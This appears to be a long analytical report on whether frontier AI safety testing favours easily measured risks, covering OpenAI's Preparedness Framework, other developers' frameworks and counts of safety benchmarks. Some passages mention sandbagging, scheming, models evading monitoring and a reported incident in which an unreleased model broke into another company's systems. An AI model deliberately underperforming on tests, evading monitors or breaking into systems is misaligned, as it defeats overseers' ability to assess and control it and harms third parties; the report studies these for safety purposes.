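Testing effort could shift toward easily measured risks even if nobody prefers easy work. Suppose 50 teams start in an easy domain and 50 in a hard one, and that each year 10% of the remaining teams in the easy domain and 40% in the hard one give up or lose their funding. After three years, about 36 teams remain in the easy domain and 11 in the hard one. The split has gone from even to more than three to one, though funders may have dropped only teams without results.

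Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. A third researcher, Carol, glimpses the central difficulty of Alice's problem, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier, which Wentworth calls flinching away. She then finds a justification, such as that the easier version is a useful step or that future AIs will solve the rest. He believes that if she is argued out of one justification, she will only find another, and that the field should instead recruit people who can make progress on the hard problems, with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist.

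The post explains how the field came to be streetlighting, but relies on other essays to argue that it is. Readers who reject that premise therefore have little reason to accept the psychological explanation, and one of them objected to treating disagreement as a cognitive defect. Another doubted that people flinch as the post describes, since researchers in the field win respect for pointing out new difficulties.

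The most important objection for testing, raised in a critical review below the post, is that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". In the allocation model's terms, Wentworth has shown that people work where k is high, but an unbiased assessor would often do the same. The reviewer also cites AI researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. A field can therefore make progress even if it looks badly misdirected on average.

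Some replies also pointed to the opposite mistake, in which researchers work for years without feedback on a problem they consider fundamental, and may turn out to have been wrong about what was fundamental. People working on easy problems at least find out when they are mistaken. In dangerous capability assessment, likewise, someone who studies a diffuse harm without any test has little protection against a bad threat model. A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with well-developed taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without confronting the central problem directly.

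These replies weaken the selection argument less than the psychological one, because the selection argument assumes only that funders reward visible progress and that progress is easier to see in some domains than in others. But whether this selection does harm still depends on what the teams that left the harder-to-measure domains would have found there.

### How tests lead to more tests

Each of the mechanisms so far could shift effort towards easily measured domains once, and a feedback loop could keep it there. Once assessors have built a test, they can run it on each new model with little extra work, and within a few years the scores form a trend. People can use the trend to forecast when models will reach a worrying level, which makes it easier to write a capability threshold for that domain. A developer that adopts the threshold commits to further testing, which funders have a clear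 reason to support.

When a model saturates a benchmark, testers have to replace it, which speeds up the shift of effort toward risks that are easy to measure. Risks without a benchmark create no such work. After OpenAI's Astra saturated ExploitBench, its testers had to build new tasks. That was a sensible response to a serious danger, but it also added to the work on hacking, a risk that already had a benchmark.

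The loop has trouble starting in diffuse domains such as manipulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research into metrics for AI's capabilities and real-world impacts remains "immature and fragmented". If two groups define manipulation differently, nobody can combine their results into a trend, however good each study is.

The loop can also distort beliefs about risk. In the example of the two invented domains, with a diffuse k of 0.05, an assessor who splits effort nine to one in favor of the crisp domain finds 19.8 units of harm there and 3.9 in the diffuse domain. An assessor who took these findings as a guide to where the danger lies would conclude that the crisp domain held 84% of it, when the true figure is 20%. Under the allocation rule, that estimate would give the crisp domain about 8 of the next 10 units of effort. If the assessor repeats this for each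 new generation of models, the extra testing in the diffuse domain gradually but only partly corrects the estimate. The split settles at about 5.3 to 4.7, which leaves the crisp domain with about twice the 2.6 units of effort it should have.

Experience can also make testing more productive, so k can depend on past effort. Suppose the diffuse k is 0.01 and the assessor has 5 units of effort to spend each year. The best choice for any single year is to put all 5 into the crisp domain, where they reveal 18.4 units of harm. But suppose that spending 2 units once on better methods would raise the diffuse k to 0.05. The assessor would reveal 2.8 fewer units of harm that year and 5.4 more every year after, although the investment might fail. An assessor who considers only the current year's results will make the best choice for each year but never make this investment.

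Several things can interrupt the loop. A real incident may draw attention to a domain that has no tests, specialists can describe a threat model before anyone knows how to score it, and funders can pay for methods without waiting for a trend. Whatever gave hacking its head start, the loop would add to the concentration of effort there, even if hacking was the right place to start testing.

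## Do developers and governments choose domains by whether they can be measured?

Habits and funding can favour measurable domains without anyone deciding that they should, but OpenAI has made measurability a written condition. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention, as a Tracked Category, only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
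2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: a plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale the framework covers, such as thousands of deaths.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors, using tools such as those available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

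OpenAI measures Tracked Categories before every covered release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. A risk must meet all five criteria to become a Tracked Category, so a domain that fails only the measurability criterion is left out of the tests that can delay a release.

### What counts as measurable

OpenAI's definition of "measurable" requires construct validity and does not mention cost, so, read literally, it doesn't favour whatever is easy to score. A quiz that a machine can mark in seconds would fail if its scores didn't track the danger, while an expensive laboratory trial could pass. OpenAI doesn't need to have a test already, as long as it could build one.

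In practice, OpenAI probably does lean toward choosing domains by whether they can be measured. It has to repeat the tests for each covered model, and it says that more frequent releases require evaluations that scale. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the document, describes Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations", which is a higher bar than being able to build an evaluation. If the only good test of a capability were a six-month study with human volunteers, the capability would meet the written definition, but OpenAI could hardly run the study for every release.

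The company can also be lenient, as its treatment of AI self-improvement shows. A model reaches the High threshold in this category if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. No automated test observes that directly. One sign of the Critical threshold is that the model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, works out that at least three generations would have gone by before OpenAI could confirm this sign. (OpenAI treats it as a lagging indicator, and gives a superhuman research agent as the leading one.)

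The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the evaluations, so readers have to look for them in OpenAI's reports on each model. Readers cannot tell from the framework alone how closely a test must track a harm before OpenAI counts the harm as measurable.

### Research Categories

OpenAI may list a capability as a Research Category if it could contribute to severe harm but does not meet the five criteria. Some are listed because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards OpenAI relies on elsewhere. For example, a model that sandbags deliberately underperforms on a test, which makes the result useless. For each Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on measurement methods and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety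 Advisory Group reviews the results periodically and may recommend changes to the rules.

OpenAI sets no High or Critical thresholds for Research Categories, but it lists a potential response for each category. One category is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long and harmful plan without human direction. Its listed response is that whenever a model reaches High in any Tracked Category, OpenAI would require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm on its own initiative. For sandbagging, OpenAI may assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true capabilities.

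This arrangement partly addresses the streetlight complaint, because it commits OpenAI to the kind of investment in better methods that worked in the hypothetical example of the two domains. The strength of the commitment is hard to judge, because OpenAI gives no budget or deadline and does not say what result would require it to start tracking a category.

### What moved in April 2025

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks. The table shows what OpenAI did with each category.

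| Risk | Place in the 2023 version | Place since April 2025 | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Part of CBRN | Tracked | Meets the five criteria |
| Cybersecurity | Own category | Tracked | Meets the five criteria |
| AI self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | Tracked | A distinct risk: plausible, net new and potentially irremediable |
| Long-range autonomy, autonomous replication | Part of model autonomy | Research Categories | Threat models not mature enough |
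| Nuclear and radiological | Part of CBRN | Research Category | Secrecy, the resources required and physical barriers |
| Persuasion | Own category | Outside the framework | Does not fit the definition of severe harm |

Measurability explains the nuclear move better than it explains the other changes, because so much of the relevant information is classified. But it is only part of the explanation. OpenAI also mentioned that fissile material is hard for a bomb-maker to get, which affects how likely the harm is whether or not anyone can measure the model's contribution. Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration also shows that secrecy does not rule out testing. OpenAI said it would consult US national security officials about how best to assess the risk. thezvi, who dislikes most of the changes, accepts this one as reasonable prioritisation.

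OpenAI said the threat model for autonomous replication was immature, an objection that concerns how replication would lead to harm and only indirectly whether it can be tested. RepliBench, a benchmark for autonomous replication, came out at about the same time as OpenAI's new framework. thezvi cited it in arguing that models were already close to replicating on their own and that OpenAI should have kept the risk in the top group. If OpenAI simply followed the available tests, the new benchmark should have been a reason to keep it there. But OpenAI may have settled its categories before it could consider RepliBench, so the timing is weak evidence either way.

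OpenAI clearly based two smaller choices on severity. It prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones, and uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category, because a biological attack could do more damage. It prioritizes research on nuclear risks over research on radiological risks for the same reason.

thezvi's broader objection is that the criteria confine the framework to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". The 2023 version had also treated unknown unknowns as a category of risk. Under the new approach, OpenAI would revise the framework once such a danger became known, which thezvi considers a completely different and worse policy, because the purpose of the old category was to prepare for dangers that nobody had identified.

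### Why persuasion left the framework

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because its framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks do not fit the criteria. It did not say that persuasion was too hard to measure. It added that many of the problems need societal solutions, such as laws on disclosing the origin of AI-generated content. OpenAI said it would forbid people to use its products to manipulate political views, and would investigate misuse.

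OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework altogether, which supports this account. If measurement had been the only obstacle, persuasion would have belonged among the Research Categories, which exist partly for capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models for this risk before release, which implies that it already had some way to assess them.

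A safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that he thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said the risk is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical, biological or cyber attack. That may be a good argument for the decision, but it is not evidence of why OpenAI made it.

Other experts disagreed with the decision. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that it ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and for people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, said it was a mistake to downgrade persuasion when language models were becoming more persuasive.

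thezvi makes a more detailed case. The blogger could find only one criterion that would technically exclude persuasion, the demand for harm that is instantaneous or irremediable, and has some sympathy with its purpose. If people can repair a harm after it begins, there is less need to prepare for it. But a sufficiently persuasive model might convince its users, including those who could stop it, that nothing was wrong, and then nobody would start the repair. In the 2023 version, OpenAI had set its Critical threshold for persuasion at a model that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. thezvi doubts that any response by society could cope with such a model.

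The strength of this argument depends on whether models can become that persuasive. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. This is evidence that models can change minds, and that this ability can do good, but it falls far short of showing that a model could talk almost anyone into anything. If models never become that persuasive, treating persuasion as a limited and reversible problem is defensible.

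Measurability may still have influenced the decision through OpenAI's definition of severity, which counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars. Investigators can add these up after an attack on a power grid, but a gradual loss of trust in elections might do great damage without anyone being able to attribute a single death or dollar to it. A diffuse harm can therefore fail the severity criterion because nobody has estimated it, and not only because someone has estimated it and found it small. OpenAI gave no estimate when it explained the removal of persuasion, so outsiders can't tell which reason applied.

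### How manipulation came back

Thirteen months later, on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers the four risks that the EU code specifies: cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. It seems that manipulation returned because a regulator had listed it, while the company's own five criteria stayed the same.

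Manipulation also came back with less analysis than the other three risks. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but not for manipulation. It sets out three tiers of increasing capability, with examples, for each of the other risks and gives manipulation only a short paragraph.

The newness of the field, which OpenAI gives as a reason, can't be the whole explanation, because the company published loss-of-control tiers even though it also calls most of them exploratory. The highest tier describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control, which is hard to measure.

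OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release makes sense for influence operations. People who run them may use many accounts, and a company can detect coordination in its own traffic that no test of the model would reveal. But monitoring begins only after people have access. It is also better at catching customers who misuse the model than at detecting the model's own slow effect on millions of ordinary users, since each conversation may look harmless.

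In the new document, OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars in losses, "arising from a single incident". This threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, but the single-incident wording fits diffuse harm badly, because such harm builds up over years. OpenAI can still include manipulation, however, because the definition gives such risks only as an example of what counts.

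Both documents may change. OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework after the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training, and does not mention the five criteria. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds when it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. It has committed to reassessing the Frontier Governance Framework at least every 12 months and to publishing material changes with its reasons.

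### Other companies and governments

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 partly informed its own criteria. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the capabilities that could cause them. It considered only outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's list looks like Meta's with measurability as a separate criterion, though Meta had a similar condition within its plausibility criterion, which required at least one threat scenario that someone could simulate. Either condition would be hard to meet for a harm that emerges from millions of conversations over several years.

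Anthropic was more direct about persuasion than OpenAI. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since revised, the company recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments because it did not think the capability was well enough understood. This is close to requiring that a capability be measurable, but Anthropic applied the reasoning only to persuasion. In the same version, it promised to test for cyber operations but set no formal threshold for them. Hacking is among the easier capabilities to score, so ease of scoring does not seem to have decided which domains got thresholds.

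Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Assessors still have to decide what counts as substantial and which contexts are high-stakes. The threshold shows that a large developer can make a written commitment on manipulation before there is an agreed way to measure it.

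In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried that the latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary instead of mandatory. The final code of July 2025 requires every company that signs the safety chapter to assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but they have more discretion over which of those to assess further.

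OpenAI asks whether a risk is measurable before deciding whether to track it. The EU code lists its four risks from the start and then requires signatories to define measurable tiers for them. A company that can't yet measure manipulation must therefore still work out tiers for it under the code, whereas OpenAI's criteria would give it a reason not to track the risk at all. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for manipulation, so it looks incomplete by the code's standard. But OpenAI describes it as a public summary of the framework that the code requires, so the full version may contain more.

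In the United States, the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It told the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. "Demonstrable" could mean that evidence of the risk already exists or that a test could show it. Slow social harms would be hard to demonstrate in either sense. But an agency with a national security remit might well have chosen the same three examples without the word "demonstrable".

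### Can an unmeasured threshold trigger anything?

The best defence of a measurability condition is that a threshold nobody can measure cannot trigger anything. Suppose a company promises to stop if its model becomes dangerously manipulative, but no test could ever show that it had. The company could keep the promise without ever doing anything, and outsiders would have no grounds to accuse it of breaking its word. OpenAI's condition at least keeps such commitments out of its rules.

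A measurable threshold does not fully protect against a risk, however, because the company can remove the whole risk category. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a troubling trend if companies lowered the priority of risks just as their systems came closer to posing them.

OpenAI restricted work on Astra only because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, so a threshold can trigger action without a clear measurement. But the domain had good tests, and their results gave the company reason for concern. In a domain with no tests, OpenAI could not rule out the danger for any model, so it would have to apply the same rule to every release or, more likely, would apply it to none.

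In OpenAI's Research Categories, the response listed for long-range autonomy depends on a score in a different domain, so the company can act on autonomy without measuring it first. OpenAI could similarly require a review of manipulation for any model that will reach more than a certain number of people. The inability to measure a domain is therefore a good reason not to set a numerical threshold for it, but not a reason to leave it out of the framework, because a company can still assign people to study it and report what they know before each release.

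An incident can also lead a developer to act without any score crossing a threshold. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Together with the evidence about Astra, the break-in also led the company to pause some training for two weeks and to expand its monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The danger, a model acting outside the limits its developer had set, seems closest to what the 2025 framework had placed among its Research Categories. The break-in gave the company evidence of this danger that its tests had not. But a break-in happens on a particular day and has a victim who can report it. Diffuse harm produces no such event, so a company that waits for an incident in domains where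 harm is diffuse may never get one.

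## What do counts of existing tests and reports show?

A company's safety framework lists the risks the company plans to test for. Researchers have counted benchmark questions, whole benchmarks and published reports to find out what people test for in practice. These counts leave out money and staff time, so they don't measure assessment share directly, but they are the best figures available.

### Six popular benchmarks

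Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list from the EU's Code of Practice. The list has 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as offensive hacking) and nine propensities (things a model tends to do, such as discriminate). The researchers found 23 commonly used benchmarks in the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They kept five: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and BBQ (social bias). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions by experts, to see whether a newer benchmark would fit the list better.

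The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests. Human experts labelled 597 of the questions as a check. Agreement between the model's labels and the experts' was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), 31.2% tested reliability, and 17.2% tested discriminatory bias. These shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. In the whole collection, 31 questions tested offensive hacking, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 tested autonomy. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

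The large percentages are less reliable than they look. The abstract describes them as shares of the questions relevant to the Code, but they exactly match the published counts divided by all the questions in each benchmark. Most of the hallucination questions are also ordinary exam questions, counted because a wrong answer is a false statement. MMLU supplied 88,648 of them. Its total of 115,700 questions matches the full public download, which is mostly training material from other datasets. Only about 14,000 questions belong to the test on which developers report scores.

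Some of the labels look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, 1,852 as tests of hallucination, and 1,855 as tests of reliability. Prandi and colleagues attribute these counts to the exam's forward-looking design, but the exam consists mostly of academic problems. It seems more likely that Gemini gave all three labels to the same questions.

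The researchers also grouped the labels under the Code's four main risks. By this measure, 88.2% of the questions covered harmful manipulation, 1.7% covered weapons of mass destruction, 0.8% covered cyber offence and 0.4% covered loss of control. The manipulation figure includes every question on hallucination and bias, and only 642 of its 171,846 questions concern persuading or deceiving anyone. Whether a model knows a fact is poor evidence of whether it could talk someone out of believing it, so these shares are weak evidence against the streetlight argument, in which manipulation is supposed to be the neglected domain and hacking the crowded one.

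At least one AI developer has made a similar substitution. In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer cites TruthfulQA as an example of a public benchmark for capabilities associated with manipulation or large-scale discrimination, but acknowledges that few public benchmarks directly target frontier risks.

### What a count of zero means

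The zeros mean that a company relying only on these six benchmarks would have no evidence about some of the capabilities most relevant to loss of control. Other groups may still test for those capabilities, because the selection left out the sources where such tests are found. The list of 23 included tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but the final six included none of them.

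The count of zero for AI research has a similar cause. Prandi and colleagues excluded benchmarks of coding accuracy because they considered them less relevant to safety. SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, was on their list but not among the final six. But OpenAI and Anthropic both used a version of it to assess whether their models could do AI research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

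Other tests already existed for several of the capabilities with no questions. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, scheming and collusion, along with manipulation, hacking and biological and chemical risks. An update by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) again included hacking and manipulation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test some aspect of AI agent safety. It classifies each benchmark by what its creators say it tests, so it can't show how well any of them work.

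Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised tests, often in confidence. They argue that these tests are not part of a standardised system of public accountability, which is the gap they set out to measure. This is a fair answer for confidential tests, but a weaker one for tests that developers describe in the public reports they issue with new models, usually called system cards. The study supports a narrower claim, that the best-known general benchmarks barely cover the most severe risks.

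Developers seldom report results on safety benchmarks that would allow comparisons between companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) checked which results developers had reported for seven leading models on nine general capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and only 5 of the 63 safety results. The safety benchmarks included Cybench for hacking, WMDP for knowledge relevant to weapons, and MakeMePay, in which a model tries to talk another model into giving it money.

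Difficulty of measurement can't explain most of these blanks, because all nine safety benchmarks already exist and produce a score. The companies may still have run safety tests. Stanford HAI notes that developers run internal evaluations and red-teaming but rarely disclose them in a common form. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, described more than a dozen tests of biology, hacking and AI research, but hardly any of them would have filled a cell in Stanford's table.

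### Known and unknown risks in 210 benchmarks

Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 safety benchmarks in their review using the Rumsfeld matrix, a grid from risk management. The matrix classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

| Category | Aware of it? | Understand it? | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Yes | Toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts | 170 |
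| Known unknown | Yes | No | New ways around a model's safeguards, which testers look for with automated search | 33 |
| Unknown known | No | Yes | Failures on data unlike the training data, which other fields have studied but safety testers overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknown | No | No | Unexpected herding when several models interact | 2 |

The last figure would be low even in a well-run field. Nobody can write a fixed test for a risk that nobody has thought of, so only exploratory methods can qualify, such as having language models generate many new test questions or observing many models as they interact. These methods still matter because developers often discover unexpected capabilities only after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point, citing the International AI Safety Report, and describes the science of evaluating frontier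 models as "not fully mature".

The grid does not divide benchmarks by risk domain. A standard hacking challenge and a standard persuasion test would both be known knowns, so the count of 170 cannot show that assessors chose the wrong domains. It is more relevant to the claim that they test the wrong things within a domain. Yu and colleagues write that the predefined prompts in most benchmarks are "optimized for ease of measurement", which is the streetlight argument. However, they recorded how each benchmark works and did not ask its designers why they built it that way.

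Other counts in the review are more informative about diffuse harm. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model gives a single reply to a single message, so any harm that builds up over a conversation goes unmeasured. And 186 use a fixed set of data, so they can't simulate a user who changes tactics.

Most of the benchmarks rely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. Of those, 14 give a principled reason for their scale, such as an industry standard or earlier research. With a pass-or-fail rate, a model that insults one user in a hundred gets the same score as one that gives one user in a hundred a workable recipe for nerve gas. This matters less in dangerous capability assessment, where assessors pick a severe harm before they write the test. But the scores still can't be used to compare risk across domains, because a model that passes 30% of the hacking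 tasks and 30% of the manipulation tasks may pose more risk in one domain than in the other.

The sample limits how far these proportions apply. Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial". They coded the results in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, at about 160 benchmarks, then continued to 210 to make sure. This method is sensible for finding the main kinds of benchmark, but the sample isn't random, and the researchers treat the exact counts as indicative. The search could also miss papers on hacking skill or virology that don't use AI safety vocabulary.

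### Who reports on social impacts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored the sources on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

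A report scored 0 on a subject if it didn't mention an evaluation, and 1 if it made a vague claim, such as that the company checks for bias. It scored 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result. Reports by developers averaged 0.77, and those by third parties averaged 2.64.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected and scored their sources. They scored each developer's report on all seven subjects, so every omission counted as a zero. They found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of a particular subject, so those studies were unlikely to score zero on it. Suppose a developer and a university each publish an equally thorough evaluation of bias and nothing else. The university would score 3, while the developer would average 0.43 because it gets zeros for the other six subjects.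 The comparison shows that outsiders often provide detail that developers leave out, but it exaggerates how much more they cover.

The 0.77 may also be too high for the reports that buyers and regulators see at launch. Based on the paper's quarterly figures, the 186 release reports average about 0.56, so the 0.77 probably includes evaluations that developers published later. The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a badly designed test can still earn a 3 if the developer describes it fully.

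Some of the differences in coverage between subjects are consistent with ease of scoring. Developers and outsiders most consistently covered sensitive content, which software can flag in a model's output. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, which no test of a model could reveal. But reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after 2023, even though developers can meter their own electricity use. The developers interviewed gave reasons for the decline other than difficulty of measurement.

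Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute and with METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models. They excluded these evaluations, which focus on subjects such as biosecurity, because those subjects fall outside the seven social impacts they scored. Their scores therefore can't be used to tell whether developers report less fully on social impacts than on weapons or hacking.

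### Tests in developers' own reports

The closest thing to a count of dangerous capability tests by domain is a November 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. The institute reviewed eight developers' reports and described the tests in four domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, autonomous AI research, and scheming and misalignment. Scheming means that a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

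The figures below tally those descriptions for four developers. Each named test or suite counts once, whatever its size, and so does an outside organisation's whole evaluation. The page counts come from the institute's references to each company's main report, and a page that covers two domains counts in both.

| Domain | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | xAI, Grok 4 |
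|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 6 tests, 12 pages | 6 tests, 5 pages | 4 tests, 3 pages | 3 tests, 1 page |
| Cybersecurity | 4 tests, 15 pages | 3 tests, 9 pages | 4 tests, 4 pages | 2 tests, 2 pages |
| Autonomous AI research | 4 tests, 12 pages | 6 tests, 9 pages | 1 test, 3 pages | None |
| Scheming and misalignment | Many methods, no clear count, 65 pages | 6 tests, 6 pages | 2 tests, 2 pages | 3 tests, 2 pages |

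Biology and chemistry have more tests than cybersecurity (19 against 13), although cybersecurity should have the most if developers simply followed ease of scoring. A hacking test is also much closer to the harm than a virology quiz is. But much of the biology testing consists of written questions, so ease of scoring may have affected how developers tested biology even if it was not why they chose to test it.

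Anthropic spent more pages on scheming than on the other three domains together. Scheming is hard to score because a model that does it well will hide it, and assessors have no known correct answer about a model's goals to check their results against. To assess it, the company used simulated conversations, monitoring during training, outside replications and studies of the model's internal workings. This is good evidence that assessors don't always avoid domains without a simple test, though it comes from one company and page counts are a crude measure of effort.

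xAI's missing tests are just as hard to explain by measurability. AI research is among the easier domains to test, because software can check whether code runs and whether a model trained with it performs better. Yet the institute's table has no such test for Grok 4, and in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, xAI was still without data on AI research. Differences between companies are in fact larger than differences between domains. The table names no test in any of the four domains for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and Meta described its tests of biology and hacking only in general terms.

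The institute's choice of domains also limits what the table can show. Manipulation has no row of its own and appears under scheming, where the institute recorded a persuasion game in xAI's report and Anthropic's checks for attempts to manipulate users. The missing row reflects how the institute organised its review, so it isn't evidence of neglect, as an empty row would have been.

The change in Anthropic's biology tests between two of its models fits the streetlight argument better. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) named ten tests for Claude Opus 4 in its July edition and six for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its November edition, all of them among the original ten. The four missing from the November list were a set of knowledge questions, an uplift trial and two rounds of expert red-teaming. All but the knowledge questions depend on people. Anthropic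 may have had good reason to skip them, because Sonnet was a smaller model than Opus and the company already had recent results. Still, if companies repeated the cheap tests for every release and saved the expensive ones for a few, testing would drift towards automation in this way.

The tally covers only 2025 models from four companies, so it can't show a trend. Companies have since changed their tests.

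### What counting misses

Tests can vary significantly in the resources they need, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on how companies test for severe risks. They also differ greatly in how much they reveal. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares the three main methods for weapons and hacking risks: automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. Automated tests are repeatable and cover a lot of ground, but they model real misuse poorly, in which a person tries something, fails and asks again.

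A count of questions gives the most weight to the evidence that is easiest to collect. The laboratory trial with 153 participants would count once, while a virology quiz could count a thousand times. But the trial is better evidence of whether models help novices with laboratory work, and no number of extra quiz questions would make up for leaving it out.

Counting tests can rank a company's priorities in the opposite order from counting its spending. Suppose a company runs five hacking benchmarks at $10,000 each and one persuasion trial at $100,000. Hacking accounts for five of its six tests, but persuasion gets two thirds of the money. An outsider who saw only the list of tests would think the company had neglected persuasion.

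Counts of public tests also leave out private ones. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a model under Meta's safety framework, divides its chemical and biological tests into public tests and two private groups, one of which targets workflows that map directly to harmful biological agents. A survey of public benchmarks would miss the tests closest to the harm. According to the report, even the full set concentrates on knowledge and experimental design and does not cover every capability an attacker might need.

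Governments publish even less. The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, but it did not release its first public analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, until two years later.

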